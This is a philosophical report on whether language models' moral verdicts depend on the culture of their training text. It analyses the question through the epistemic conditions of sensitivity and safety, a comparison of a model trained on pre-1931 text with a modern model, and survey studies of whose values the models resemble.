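# Whether language models' moral verdicts depend on the culture of their training text, and what that means for moral knowledge

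## The claim and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from an enormous body of existing text, called its corpus. People who ask these programs moral questions usually get answers. The people who wrote any corpus approve of some things and condemn others, so a model trained on different people's writing might well give different answers. People's moral opinions also tend to follow those of the place and century they grew up in, and philosophers have long asked whether opinions formed that way can count as knowledge.

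*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) compared talkie-1930, a language model trained on English text published before 1931, with GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2026. Both models completed the same unfinished sentences about twelve contested acts, giving a judgment and a reason for each. For marriage between a man and a woman of different races, talkie's completion was "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage." Other sentences concerned contraception, the death penalty and paid work for married women. The two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve acts. That figure doesn't estimate how often they would disagree on moral questions in general, because the researchers looked for disputed acts and drew four of the twelve from a list ranked by how far American survey answers had moved over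 the decades.

In this report, a verdict is a model's output that an act or practice is right, wrong, good or bad. A corpus is differently moralized if its writers praise and condemn different things from the writers of the model's actual training text. A verdict shows corpus dependence if it would differ had the model learned from a differently moralized corpus. Researchers can test for this by training a model twice, on different corpora. The same claim about people could never be tested this way, because nobody can raise the same person in two different centuries.

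The harder question is what corpus dependence would show about moral knowledge. Suppose a model would have given the opposite verdict if it had been trained on other books. Whether it follows that the model does not know its actual verdict is right depends on what knowledge requires. Two conditions from the theory of knowledge, sensitivity and safety, make this question precise.

### From corpus to verdict

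Training begins with prediction, in a stage that developers call pretraining. The program takes a stretch of the corpus and assigns a probability to every word that might come next (strictly, to every token, which is a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine those probabilities, so that the word the author really wrote becomes more probable. Over the whole corpus, the procedure lowers the average of

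−log P(next word | the words before it).

That formula has no term for right or wrong. Moral opinions enter through the training text, because authors write theirs down. If most writers in the corpus follow a mention of some practice with approval, approving words become the likely continuation. In *Introducing talkie* (2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford report that talkie-1930 has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law.

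A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant by tuning it on chosen examples and ratings. Levine and colleagues wanted to limit modern influence at this stage too, so they took their examples from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. To improve the model further, they had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rate talkie's responses, and they trained talkie towards the responses that it rated higher. Talkie's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. They concede that such feedback inevitably makes the model more modern; an earlier, smaller version of talkie wrote in listicles after this training. A rater's moral preferences can affect a model in the same way as its preferences about format. A difference between two models'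 verdicts may therefore come from the corpus, the post-training, or both.

A trained language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, and each answer it gives is a draw from them. Yakura and colleagues therefore sampled 25 completions for each sentence and looked at which way the majority went. They found answers on both sides for euthanasia and the physical discipline of children. In 94 of 300 draws, GPT-5.5 commented on the question instead of taking a side, and the researchers then limited it to two options. Talkie misread a sentence about a woman ending a pregnancy as being about childbirth until the researchers added the word "deliberately".

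A verdict is better treated as a distribution over answers than as a single sentence. P<sub>C</sub>(wrong | q) is the probability that a model trained on corpus C calls the act in question q wrong. The verdict is corpus dependent if this probability differs noticeably from P<sub>D</sub>(wrong | q) for some corpus D with different moral views, when the post-training and the wording of the question are held fixed. Corpus dependence comes in degrees, from a slight shift in the odds to a full reversal. The contrast between talkie and GPT-5.5 illustrates the claim but doesn't test it, because the two models also differ in size, capability and post-training. To allow closer comparisons, Levine and colleagues trained a second model on modern web text, with talkie's architecture and the same amount of computation.

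### Sensitivity and safety

Bertrand Russell devised a case in which someone looks at a clock that reads noon, and it is noon, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. The person has a true belief and a decent reason for it, but few would say they know the time, because the belief is true only by luck. Since the 1960s, philosophers working on the theory of knowledge have spent much of their effort trying to say what kind of luck this is.

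Robert Nozick's answer was that the belief does not respond to the fact. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridgement of his 1981 book, requires of a person who knows some proposition p that if p were false, the person would not believe it. In notation:

Sensitivity: ¬p □→ ¬B(p)

Here ¬ means "not", B(p) means that the person believes p, and q □→ r means "if q were true, r would be true". The condition concerns what the person would believe in only those situations most like the actual one in which p is false. Someone who looks out of the window and believes that there is a tree in the garden meets the condition, because if nobody had planted one, they would see a lawn and believe something else. The person with the stopped clock fails it, because at a minute past noon they would have looked at the same motionless hands and still believed that it was noon. Nozick added a second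 condition, that if p were true the person would believe it, and used the term "sensitivity" in connection with both. More recent writers mostly use it only for the condition above.

Safety turns the test around and starts from the belief. A belief is safe if the person could not easily have been wrong. In the version that Ernest Sosa proposed in 1999, if the person were to believe p, then p would be true:

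Safety: B(p) □→ p

This looks like sensitivity with its two halves swapped and negated, and for ordinary "if" statements that would make the two conditions equivalent. But the same change can turn a true statement about what would have happened into a false one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* explains why with an example from the philosopher David Lewis. Suppose Olga would have gone to a party even if Boris had gone, while Boris stayed away only because Olga was there. Then "if Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone" is true, but "if Olga had not gone, Boris would still not have gone" is false.

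The belief about the tree is also safe, assuming an ordinary garden in decent light. The belief based on the stopped clock is unsafe, since the person could easily have looked a few minutes earlier and got the time wrong. A belief can also meet one condition without meeting the other. Suppose Mary's unreliable thermometer happens to show her temperature correctly as 38°C. In the nearest situation in which her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it, so her belief is sensitive. In another situation almost as near, she reads the thermometer and gets a wrong answer, so her belief is unsafe. My belief that I am not a disembodied brain in a vat, fed with false experiences, is insensitive, because I would still hold it if I were one. It is nevertheless safe if no such situation is anywhere near the actual one.

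Safety theorists disagree about how much error to tolerate and which errors to count. Duncan Pritchard requires the belief to be true in all of the very closest situations and in most of the other nearby ones. Timothy Williamson allows no error in any close case, and he also counts errors about propositions similar to the one believed. Clarke-Doane and Baras (2019), in *Modal Security*, use an example to motivate counting these errors. A diner works out tips by a faulty rule that happens to give the right answer for 20% of $9.98. The correct answer could not have been different, and the diner, applying the rule, could not easily have got this sum wrong. The belief still seems lucky, because the same rule would have failed on the next bill. Clarke-Doane and Baras follow Williamson on this point and define a belief that p as safe if the believer could not easily have had a false belief about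 p, or about any similar enough proposition, by the same method.

The definition of sensitivity must also hold fixed the method by which the person forms the belief, as Nozick's own example shows. A grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. Had he been ill, the family would have kept him away and told her he was fine, to spare her feelings. She would then still have believed he was well, so the simple condition denies that she knows something she can plainly see. Nozick therefore held fixed the method by which the belief came about. She actually looks at the boy, whereas if he were ill she would rely on what relatives told her, so her mistake in that case does not count against her. Baumann states the repaired condition in *Nozick's defense of closure*: if p were false and the person used method M to settle whether p, the person would not believe p by using M. Clarke-Doane and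 Baras observe that safety needs the same repair, because otherwise her belief would be unsafe merely because the boy could easily have fallen ill.

The repair requires us to say where one method ends and another begins. "Using one's eyes" is a method, and so is "looking at a large object, close by, in good light", and a belief may be safe under one description and unsafe under the other. Philosophers call this the generality problem and have no agreed solution. The problem is also significant for language models, where the method might be training on this very corpus or training on whatever people happen to have written.

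### Three questions that sound alike

A moral verdict is corpus-dependent if it would change with the corpus, sensitive if it would change with the moral truth, and safe if the same method could not easily have produced a false verdict. These properties are easy to confuse in ordinary speech. An engineer who calls a model's answers "sensitive to the training data" means that they are corpus-dependent, whereas an epistemologist who calls a belief sensitive means that it would not be held if it were false. Below, "sensitivity" always has the epistemologist's meaning.

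An answer can depend entirely on the training corpus and still be both sensitive and safe. For example, a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany. If we rewrote every document in its corpus to make Hamburg the capital and trained again, the new model would answer Hamburg. The original answer is still sensitive, because if Hamburg really were the capital, people would have written so and the model would have learned it from them. It is also safe, because the many people who write about Germany could not easily have been mistaken about its capital. Corpus dependence does no harm here, because the model learns the fact through the corpus.

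A verdict that doesn't depend on the training corpus can still be insensitive to the moral truth. Suppose a developer adds a rule that makes a model answer "wrong" to every question about lying. The model would give that answer whatever text it was trained on and whatever the moral truth about lying was.

So we can't conclude that a model lacks moral knowledge just because its verdicts depend on its training text. We also need a premise about how reliable the people who wrote that text are on moral questions. What people write about capital cities follows the facts closely, but writers of the 1920s and writers of the 2020s say very different things about the morality of interracial marriage, and at least one group is wrong.

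### Belief, moral truth and knowledge in language models

That last remark assumes that moral judgments can be mistaken. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks, and the argument assumes it without endorsing it. Without realism, the question loses much of its point. If "wrong" meant only "disapproved of in this society", talkie might be correct about its authors' society and GPT-5.5 correct about ours, and their verdicts would not conflict.

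The two conditions are also defined in terms of belief, and whether language models believe anything is disputed, so this report applies the conditions to verdicts instead. A verdict is sensitive if the model, using the same method, would not have given it had it been false. It is safe if the same method could not easily have produced a false verdict on that question or a similar one. Because verdicts are distributions, "given" has to mean something like "given in most draws". A verdict might meet both conditions and still not be knowledge, because there is no belief behind it or for some other reason.

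In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) considered the wider question of what it could mean for a language model to know something. They translated five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions a model could meet, and then asked philosophers and computer scientists for their views on the definitions. They treated a model as believing a proposition when its confidence in that proposition is high relative to the alternatives.

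| Knowledge as | A model knows p when | Reception |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | p is true, and the model is confident of p and of everything that follows from p, and of nothing that contradicts p | 49% of philosophers disagreed; 52% of computer scientists agreed |
| Justified true belief | p is true, the model is confident of p, and there is a rationale that people can at least partly trace | 47% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists agreed |
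| A basic state of its own kind | the model has p in its "knowledge bank" | 84% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | p is true, and the model is confident of p only because of a concern for truth | 62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists agreed |
| Successful prediction | the model probably has true beliefs about p and about the relevant consequences of p | 60% of philosophers disagreed; computer scientists were split |

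Whether a model counts as knowing something can depend on the definition of knowledge. When Fierro and colleagues questioned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, it answered that platypuses are mammals, that they lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. By the strict true-belief definition, it does not know that platypuses are mammals, because its other two answers together imply that they are not. By the justified-belief definition, it does know this, because it could give sound reasons when asked to reason step by step.

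The survey drew 105 respondents, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. When asked whether language models currently know anything, 11% of the philosophers said yes and 54% said no, while 34% of the computer scientists said yes and 31% said no. More people in both groups accepted that models could know things in theory, with 24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists saying so. The respondents were volunteers from mailing lists and research groups, answering about the models of 2024, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the gap between the professions is wide enough to take more seriously.

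Neither sensitivity nor safety is among the five definitions. Fierro and colleagues cite Nozick as a source for justified true belief, which is odd, because in the essay they cite he argues for the tracking conditions described above. Omitting sensitivity and safety matters a good deal for moral verdicts. A model trained on the books of 1930 might give verdicts on race and marriage that never contradict one another, with a rationale for each that can be traced to its training text. A model trained on the web of the 2020s might do both equally well. Tests of consistency and of traceable reasons could not distinguish the two models, because neither test measures how the people who wrote the training text formed their opinions, or whether they would have written anything different had the moral truth been otherwise.

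## Sensitivity: whether the verdict would change if the moral truth were different

Suppose the moral truth had been different. On one common view of what moral facts are, nobody would have written a different word. That view supports an argument that language models' moral verdicts are insensitive:

1. A model's corpus fixes its verdict on a moral question, given its post-training and the wording of the question.
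2. What people wrote fixes the corpus.
3. Moral facts do not cause people to write anything.
4. So if the moral facts had been different, people would have written the same things, and the model would have given the same verdict.
5. So the verdict is insensitive.

The first step is a simplification, since verdicts also depend on the model's design, the random numbers used to start its training and its developers' choices. This doesn't matter much, because if moral facts have no effects, they don't affect these other factors either.

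The argument depends most on step 3. Baras (2020), in *No need to get up from the armchair*, attributes this step to robust moral realists, who hold that moral truths are objective and irreducible to the kinds of facts that the sciences study. To them, a fact about what people ought to do doesn't seem able to cause anything. Baras concedes that this doesn't follow from the definition of the view. (Dualists also think that minds and bodies are very different, yet hold that they affect each other.) Other realists reject step 3. Kim Sterelny and Ben Fraser, for instance, hold roughly that moral truths are truths about what enhances cooperation. People notice when cooperation breaks down and write about it, so on this account different moral facts could well have led to a different corpus.

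Sensitivity holds the method fixed, so the result depends on how the method is described. If the method is "training on exactly this text", no verdict could change, and even the answer that Berlin is the capital of Germany would count as insensitive. That would make the argument too easy. A fairer description is "training on what people write", which lets the text vary with what people would have written. Under that description, steps 1 and 2 are not enough, and the argument needs step 3.

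Hill makes the corresponding argument about people in *From Isolation to Skepticism*. Take the belief that torturing babies for fun is wrong, and compare two situations in which it is false. In the first, everything else is as it actually is, including our beliefs. In the second, our beliefs are different too. The first is closer to the actual world because it matches in every physical and psychological detail, and if moral facts have no effects, our beliefs can stay the same without any break in the laws of nature. We would therefore still hold the belief in the closest situation where it is false, so it is not sensitive. A language model only adds the training text, the training run and the output to the details held fixed. So the argument threatens the moral beliefs of the people who wrote the training text as much as the model's verdicts, and it does not rely on the claim that a different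 corpus would have produced different verdicts.

This worry can remain even when there are good arguments for the verdict. Clarke-Doane (2015), in *Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality*, separates defending our moral beliefs from explaining how they come to be reliable. One might expect such an explanation to show that if the moral truths had been different, our beliefs would have been different too. A model may produce excellent arguments that slavery is wrong, but we would still lack an explanation of how training on human writing led it to the truth.

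### Basic moral principles

Clarke-Doane and Baras divide moral truths into two kinds. Those they call explanatorily basic link a non-moral description to a moral one, as in "causing pain for fun is wrong", and hold necessarily. They argue that such truths must exist because the moral supervenes on the non-moral, meaning two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. So if an act is wrong, it is a necessary truth that any act fitting its complete non-moral description is wrong. Non-basic moral truths are contingent. "Hitler was wicked" is one, because he might have lived differently.

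Basic moral principles cause trouble for the test itself. On David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker's account of conditionals, "if A were true, C would be true" holds when C is true in the closest possible situations in which A is true. If A is impossible, there are no such situations, so the conditional is automatically, or "vacuously", true. Suppose a model's verdict is that causing pain for fun is wrong, and that this is a necessary truth. "If this were false, the model would not have given it as its verdict" then has an impossible condition, so it is true, and the verdict is sensitive. If a model gave the opposite verdict, that verdict would be insensitive, because it would be false in the actual world and the model would have given it anyway.

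A verdict on a basic moral principle, then, is sensitive exactly when it is true. If talkie-1930 and GPT-5.5 gave conflicting verdicts on such a principle, only the correct verdict would be sensitive, and nobody could tell which one that was without first settling the moral question.

A language model deserves no credit for passing the sensitivity test vacuously, because a broken computer can do the same. In an example from Clarke-Doane and Baras, Jan relies on a computer to tell him which numbers are prime. The computer is stuck on the answer "prime", and the last ten numbers he entered happened to be prime. Each answer is a necessary truth, so Jan's beliefs are all sensitive on the Lewis-Stalnaker account, although the computer checked nothing. Clarke-Doane and Baras say the problem is that Jan's beliefs are not safe, since he could easily have entered a number that wasn't prime.

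One reply is that not all conditionals about impossible cases are true. Hill asks whether we would have a duty to torture babies if God commanded it. People who think that God's existence is impossible can sensibly say no, but on the Lewis-Stalnaker account "yes" and "no" are both true answers. Hill concludes that we need to compare impossible situations as well as possible ones. Baras is inclined to agree, and applies the idea to the badness of pain. If, impossibly, causing pain were not bad, we would still believe that it was, because its badness is not one of the causes of our belief. People would also have written the same books about it, and models trained on those books would still call it bad.

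Hill considers ranking every impossible situation as more distant than every possible one. This would not make the situations he compared too distant to matter for sensitivity. Both are impossible, so the one in which our beliefs stay the same would still be the closer of the two.

This reply may also undermine beliefs that its supporters want to keep. Bhogal's *Explanationism vs Modalism in Debunking (and Theory Choice)* describes a dilemma that Clarke-Doane has raised for people who use sensitivity to attack moral belief. On the standard account, beliefs in basic moral truths are trivially sensitive. But if we count impossible cases, the demand for sensitivity also threatens the belief that there is a table in the room. Some philosophers hold that there are no tables, only atoms arranged in the shape of a table. If they were right, everything would look the same and we would still believe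 in tables. Clarke-Doane and Baras make the same point about the principles that connect conscious experience with the physical world. Our beliefs about those principles would have been the same even if the principles had been different.

One could accept the result for both tables and morals. Doing so would matter less for tables, because someone who doubts that the atoms amount to a table can still put a cup on them, but someone who doubts that pain is bad has lost a reason to act. Accepting both would also mean giving up the idea that moral verdicts have a special problem, and that a model's moral verdicts are more doubtful than its answers about tables.

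Another reply, which Clarke-Doane suggested in 2012, is that we need only be able to conceive of the moral facts being different, whether or not they could have been. We seem able to do this, since people who understand moral words perfectly well disagree about what is wrong. Leng objects in *Debunking, Supervenience, and Hume's Principle* that many philosophers regard supervenience itself as a conceptual truth, one that anybody who understands moral language accepts. If they are right, we can't coherently imagine different moral facts without also imagining different natural facts. And if the natural facts were different, we could no longer assume that people would have had the same beliefs or written the same books.

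Leng thinks that when two people agree on every natural fact and still disagree about an act, their disagreement shows only that each can conceive of the moral facts differing from what they take them to be. To assess sensitivity, they would have to conceive of the moral facts differing from what they really are while the natural facts stay the same, and disagreement doesn't show that anyone can do this. Similarly, if two language models give opposite verdicts, at least one is wrong, but this doesn't show what either would have answered if the moral truth were different.

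Leng compares morality with arithmetic. If one and one made zero, a lion behind one bush and a lion behind the next would make no lions, and our ancestors' lives would have been very different. We have no comparable principle for working out what would have to change for children's lives to be worthless. Supervenience allows the change to be only in the spin of some distant particle, in which case the corpus might stay the same. Leng replies that the closest such world would more plausibly be one in which children could not suffer or act for themselves, and people living among such children would surely write differently about them. This reply makes the argument from step 3 harder to complete but doesn't refute it.

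So whether a verdict on a basic principle is sensitive depends on how we treat impossible cases, and nothing about the training run affects the answer. Baras argues that if robust realism is right, detailed empirical research can't settle whether our moral beliefs as a whole are sensitive, because the open questions are all philosophical. If that is correct, experiments on training data can't settle the question for models either. For example, retraining a model on a hundred corpora wouldn't show whether its verdict that pain is bad is sensitive.

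### Moral claims that depend on ordinary facts

Many moral questions are about particular acts or practices, and the answers depend partly on their effects. Clarke-Doane and Baras argue that beliefs about such questions, if true, are sensitive. If Hitler had not been wicked, he would have acted differently, and we would have believed something different about him. There may also be a possible situation in which he did everything he did and genocide was acceptable, but it is much further from the actual world, so it doesn't affect whether our belief is sensitive.

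The verdict that it is wrong to smoke in a closed car with a small child inside combines a basic principle, that it is wrong to do someone serious harm for a small pleasure, with the fact that tobacco smoke harms children. To test whether the verdict is sensitive, we imagine the closest situation in which it is false, one where the smoke is harmless. Doctors who compared smokers' children with other children would have found no extra illness, so health authorities and parents' magazines would have issued no warnings. People would still have complained about the smell. A model trained on the resulting text would probably call smoking in the car inconsiderate but not wrong. The actual verdict is therefore probably sensitive, because the medical evidence reaches the model through its training text.

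Ordinary facts can also affect a verdict by being described in the question. The same model, trained on the same corpus, may give one verdict when a user describes a broken arm and another when a user describes a harmless prank.

Sometimes, though, a harm doesn't make it into the text. Before 1931 hardly anyone had studied what other people's smoke does to children. A model trained only on text from that period would probably not condemn smoking in a car with children, although the smoke was just as harmful then. The model would then fail Nozick's other condition, that one would believe the claim if it were true.

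Interracial marriage is a case where sensitivity fails. When Yakura and colleagues had talkie-1930 complete a sentence about such marriages, the reason in the completion was that differences of race are hostile to harmony. In our own world, difference of race does not itself ruin marriages, so we can see the failure without imagining a different world. People wrote that it did, and the model learned to continue their sentences. Whether people write truthfully about a harmless practice depends on whether they look at its effects and whether they want to condemn it for other reasons.

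Hill objects that beliefs like "Hitler was evil" meet the sensitivity condition too easily. He imagines a community whose members believe that an undetectable ghost follows everyone over five feet tall, and that this is a necessary truth. Suppose they happen to be right, and believe that a ghost followed Hitler. The closest situation in which no ghost followed him is one in which he was shorter, and then they would not have believed that one did. Their belief is sensitive, but it would be odd to call it knowledge, since nothing about ghosts influenced it. Hill allows the community's beliefs to be consistent, so we can't explain the oddity by saying that they are incoherent. A model trained on the community's writing would also give answers about ghosts that varied correctly with height.

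The smoking verdict has the same structure. It would change if the smoke were harmless, so it responds to the factual half of the claim. The authors assume the moral half, that causing such harm is wrong, and the test does not check it. As Hill points out, the moral sceptic accepts that we know what Hitler did but doubts whether doing such things makes a person evil.

This kind of sensitivity is still worth having, because many moral disagreements are partly about a practice's effects, and a model whose verdicts follow the evidence about those effects will be wrong less often. But nobody can establish that a verdict is sensitive without assuming the principle behind it. People who condemn marriage between castes could argue that their belief about a particular couple is sensitive, because nobody would have objected if the couple had belonged to the same caste. If their principle is false,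 the belief is also false and therefore insensitive, but they could not discover this by running the test. Baras notes that we must first decide whether we may assume that our moral beliefs are true. If we may not, he argues, we should expect most of them to be false, because countless rival sets of moral claims would be just as likely to be correct.

### Whether imitation preserves sensitivity

A language model learns to continue what people wrote, so it is tempting to think that its verdicts inherit whatever sensitivity the authors' beliefs had. The logic is less obliging. Let p be the claim that a practice is wrong, A that the experts who write about it condemn it, and M that the model condemns it. Suppose that both of these hold:

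¬p □→ ¬A

¬A □→ ¬M

It doesn't follow that ¬p □→ ¬M, because the closest situation in which the experts are silent may be quite unlike the closest one in which the practice is harmless. If doctors had not condemned smoking in cars, the likeliest reason is that nobody had studied the question. In that case the public would never have heard of a danger, and the model would not condemn the practice either. But if the smoke had been harmless, there might still have been studies, and an early one might have started a scare that later ones disproved. Newspapers could have gone on repeating the scare for years, and a model would have learned it from them. To get from the experts' sensitivity to the model's, we need a different second premise:

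(¬p ∧ ¬A) □→ ¬M

If the practice were harmless and the experts therefore didn't condemn it, the model wouldn't condemn it either. Several stages of a model's production could make this false.

Training text is filtered before developers select from it. Talkie's corpus consists of English text that people published before 1931 and libraries kept. The people subjected to a practice often know most about its effects, but those who were children or servants seldom got into print. Developers then make their own selection. A developer who removed every document defending some practice because such documents are offensive would also remove any evidence that the defenders were right.

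Averaging over many writers can make a model's verdict insensitive to the moral truth, even when some of the writers' beliefs are sensitive to it and no documents are filtered out. Pretraining pushes a model's probabilities towards the proportions in its corpus. Suppose everyone who writes about a practice condemns it, but 30% of them would stop if it were harmless, in which case 70% of the text would still condemn it. An idealized model that matched these proportions would go from P(wrong) = 1 to P(wrong) = 0.7, so it would still call the practice wrong in most of its sampled answers.

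Averaging can also increase sensitivity. If each of 101 authors independently has a 60% chance of condemning a harmful practice and a 40% chance of condemning a harmless one, the majority will condemn a harmful practice about 98% of the time and a harmless one about 2% of the time. A model that reported the majority view could therefore be far more sensitive than any of the people it learned from. The calculation assumes that the authors judge independently, which real authors rarely do, since they read one another and go to the same churches and schools.

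Post-training can also reduce or restore sensitivity. A developer worried about lawsuits might train a model to condemn a practice whatever the evidence showed, making the verdict insensitive however good the corpus was. If the people rating a model's answers know the evidence better than the average author, their ratings could restore a sensitivity that averaging had removed. Levine and colleagues used a modern model to rate talkie's answers, so whatever that rater had learned from its own corpus could influence the result.

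A model's parameters stay fixed once training ends. If a practice became harmless last month, a model that finished training last year would still condemn it unless the user's question or a search result mentioned the change. For practices whose effects change quickly, the closest situation in which the verdict is false may be one in which the change came too late for the model to learn of it.

### Whether knowledge requires sensitivity

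This matters for moral knowledge only if knowledge requires sensitivity, and many philosophers deny that it does. Jonathan Vogel objects with an example of inductive knowledge. Someone leaves ice cubes in a glass outdoors on a hot day, goes inside, and hours later believes that they have melted. This person would believe so even if they had not melted, so the belief is insensitive, but it still seems to be knowledge.

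Moral verdicts often rest on the same kind of reasoning. If a user asks about a dog left in a closed car on a hot afternoon, a model will probably answer that leaving it there was wrong. The model would have given the same answer if unusual shade and wind had kept the car cool and the user hadn't mentioned it. It would be strange to deny that a person who judged the case this way knew that leaving the dog was wrong, and the model should not have to meet a higher standard.

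Another objection is that sensitivity conflicts with closure, the principle that people can extend their knowledge by deducing what follows from it, which we normally accept. My belief that there is a tree in the garden is sensitive. If the tree is there, it follows that I am not a brain in a vat with a false experience of a tree, but my belief that I am not such a brain is insensitive. Similarly, "Smoking in that car was wrong" entails that some acts are wrong. The verdict about the car may be sensitive, for the reasons above. But if we let impossible cases count, then even if nothing at all were wrong, people would have written the same books and the model would still have classified some acts as wrong. So if sensitivity were the whole test for knowledge, someone could know that smoking in that car was wrong without knowing that any acts are wrong.

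Nozick accepted the failure of closure. He thought it explained why sceptical arguments seem so hard to answer even though we know a great deal about gardens and trees. Other defenders of sensitivity have tried to limit the failure. Hill describes a refinement Timothy Williamson offered on the sensitivity theorist's behalf. On this version, to know p, a person needs some sensitive belief q that entails p, where the falsity of p would not explain how the person could falsely believe q. This allows ordinary deductions, so someone who sees an oak can know that there is a tree. It still rules out my knowing that I am not a brain in a vat, because being one would explain why I falsely believed in the tree.

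Sensitivity also accounts well for the stopped clock and for lotteries. Someone who believes that their ticket has lost, purely because of the odds, would believe the same if it had won, and most people hesitate to call this knowledge. But the ice cube case has the same structure, so defenders of sensitivity need to explain why only the lottery ticket seems to be a problem. In *Knowledge is Believing Something Because It's True*, Bogardus and Perrin (2020) reject both sensitivity and safety as accounts of knowledge and defend the view stated in the title. Their view brings back the question of whether moral truths can explain what anyone believes.

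The objections are strong enough that insensitivity alone doesn't show that a verdict falls short of knowledge. Insensitivity is a sign that something is wrong when a method fails to detect a truth it could easily have detected, as with writers who never looked at the marriages they condemned, but not in the case of the dog.

### What retraining can show

Corpus dependence and sensitivity are both defined by comparing the actual verdict with the verdict of a model trained on other text, but the two definitions use different text. Let V(X) be the verdict of a model trained on corpus X, with the question and the post-training held fixed, and let C be the actual corpus. The verdict is corpus dependent if V(D) differs from V(C) for some corpus D, however people came to write it. Let C* be the corpus that people would have written if the verdict had been false. The verdict is sensitive if V(C*)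 differs from V(C).

A verdict can easily be corpus dependent but insensitive, because C* may be the same as C, or so similar that the verdict doesn't change, while some quite different corpus D would reverse it. Verdicts about basic moral principles are like this if robust realism is true and impossible cases count. A verdict can also be corpus dependent and sensitive, like the one about smoking, where C* lacks the medical warnings. If no change of corpus could alter a verdict, changing C to C* couldn't alter it, so a verdict has to be corpus dependent to be sensitive, setting aside vacuous passes and facts that reach the model through the question or through post-training.

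If a model's verdict reverses when an experimenter retrains it on different text, this therefore shows that the verdict could respond to the moral truth through the corpus, but not that it does. Books from 1930 can't stand in for C* on interracial marriage, because interracial marriage was no more wrong in 1930 than it is now. A better comparison is possible in principle for verdicts that rest on ordinary facts. For example, surgery became much less dangerous after surgeons began to use antiseptics. Researchers could train one model on text from before that change and another on text from after it, then ask both whether it is wrong to urge a patient to have a non-urgent operation. If the verdicts differed, the researchers would still have to rule out other changes in those decades as the cause.

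## Surveys of whose moral answers the models resemble

Few researchers can afford to train large models on different corpora. A much cheaper method is to give finished models questionnaires that social scientists have already put to people around the world, and see whose answers theirs resemble. If a model's verdicts depend on its corpus, they should resemble the views of the people who wrote most of it. Those people are disproportionately WEIRD, psychologists' shorthand for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.

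### How the comparison works

Researchers mostly use two questionnaires. The World Values Survey has collected people's views on morals and beliefs in more than 100 countries since 1981. Its seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, has 290 questions on religion, politics, work, family and other topics. In nineteen of them, people rate an action, such as divorce, euthanasia or terrorism, from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10 ("always justifiable"). The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, now in its second version, has 36 statements on six themes: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. People rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement describes them. The answers to the nineteen survey questions are close to moral verdicts, while the answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire are self-descriptions, which are odd to request from a language model.

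Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, used both. They told each model to reply only with a number, asked it each question twenty times, and averaged the replies. This gives a list of nineteen numbers for each model, one per question. Each person who took the survey has a list of the same kind, so the lists can be compared for similarity.

Some people give high ratings to everything. To remove that habit, Haslett and colleagues standardized each list: they subtracted the respondent's average rating from every rating and divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings spread. They then computed the cosine similarity of two lists u and v:

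cos(u, v) = Σuᵢvᵢ / (√Σuᵢ² × √Σvᵢ²)

The result is 1 if two respondents order and space the acts the same way, about 0 if their lists are unrelated, and −1 if one list is the reverse of the other. Here is an invented example with three acts and two people.

| | Divorce | Beating one's child | Death penalty | Standardized scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 9 | 1 | 2 | 1.40, −0.84, −0.56 |
| Ann | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1.22, −1.22, 0 |
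| Ben | 2 | 5 | 8 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |

The model's similarity is 0.92 to Ann and −0.80 to Ben. Ann and the model both rate divorce as much more justifiable than beating a child, whereas Ben rates divorce as the least justifiable of the three.

Because the scores are standardized, two respondents can have a high similarity and still give opposite verdicts on a particular act. Suppose Carol answers 10, 4 and 7, two points above Ann each time. Her standardized scores are the same as Ann's, so their similarity is a perfect 1, yet Carol puts the death penalty in the upper half of the scale and Ann puts it in the lower half. The measure compares moral priorities, so it would not detect a model that was uniformly stricter or more lenient than everybody.

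### Early studies

Some of the earliest evidence came from summaries instead of questionnaires. In 2021, before OpenAI released GPT-3 to the public, Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues asked it to summarize texts with strong moral commitments (*The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, 2026). Its summaries presented an Australian firearms policy as a threat to liberty, a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel as a call for immigration control, and Simone de Beauvoir's feminist criticism as dating advice. Its summaries of United Nations and UNESCO documents were more faithful, perhaps because many countries had already negotiated the wording of those documents.

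GPT-3 had gone through very little post-training at that stage, so its corpus is a more likely source of these distortions than a modern assistant's would be. More than 93% of the training text was in English. About 98% of people in Northern Europe had internet access, compared with 29% in Africa. But Johnson and colleagues picked the texts themselves and interpreted the summaries by reading them, so we can't infer from their cases how often such distortions occurred.

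In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) gave the World Values Survey to one of OpenAI's GPT models, sampled 1,000 responses to each question, and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. Across 262 survey variables, the model's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, and then to a group that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. They were furthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. The researchers also correlated the model's answers with the average answers in each country. Among the 49 countries with a published measure of cultural distance from the United States, these correlations tended to be weaker the greater that distance was (r = −0.70).

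The match was better in countries where more people use the internet (r = 0.69), incomes are higher (0.85), and scores are higher on the UN's human development index (0.85), which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. Since these things tend to go together, we can't tell from the correlations which of them matters. On two of the main dimensions along which the nations' answers varied, the model was an outlier from all the nations, so it didn't simply answer like a typical American.

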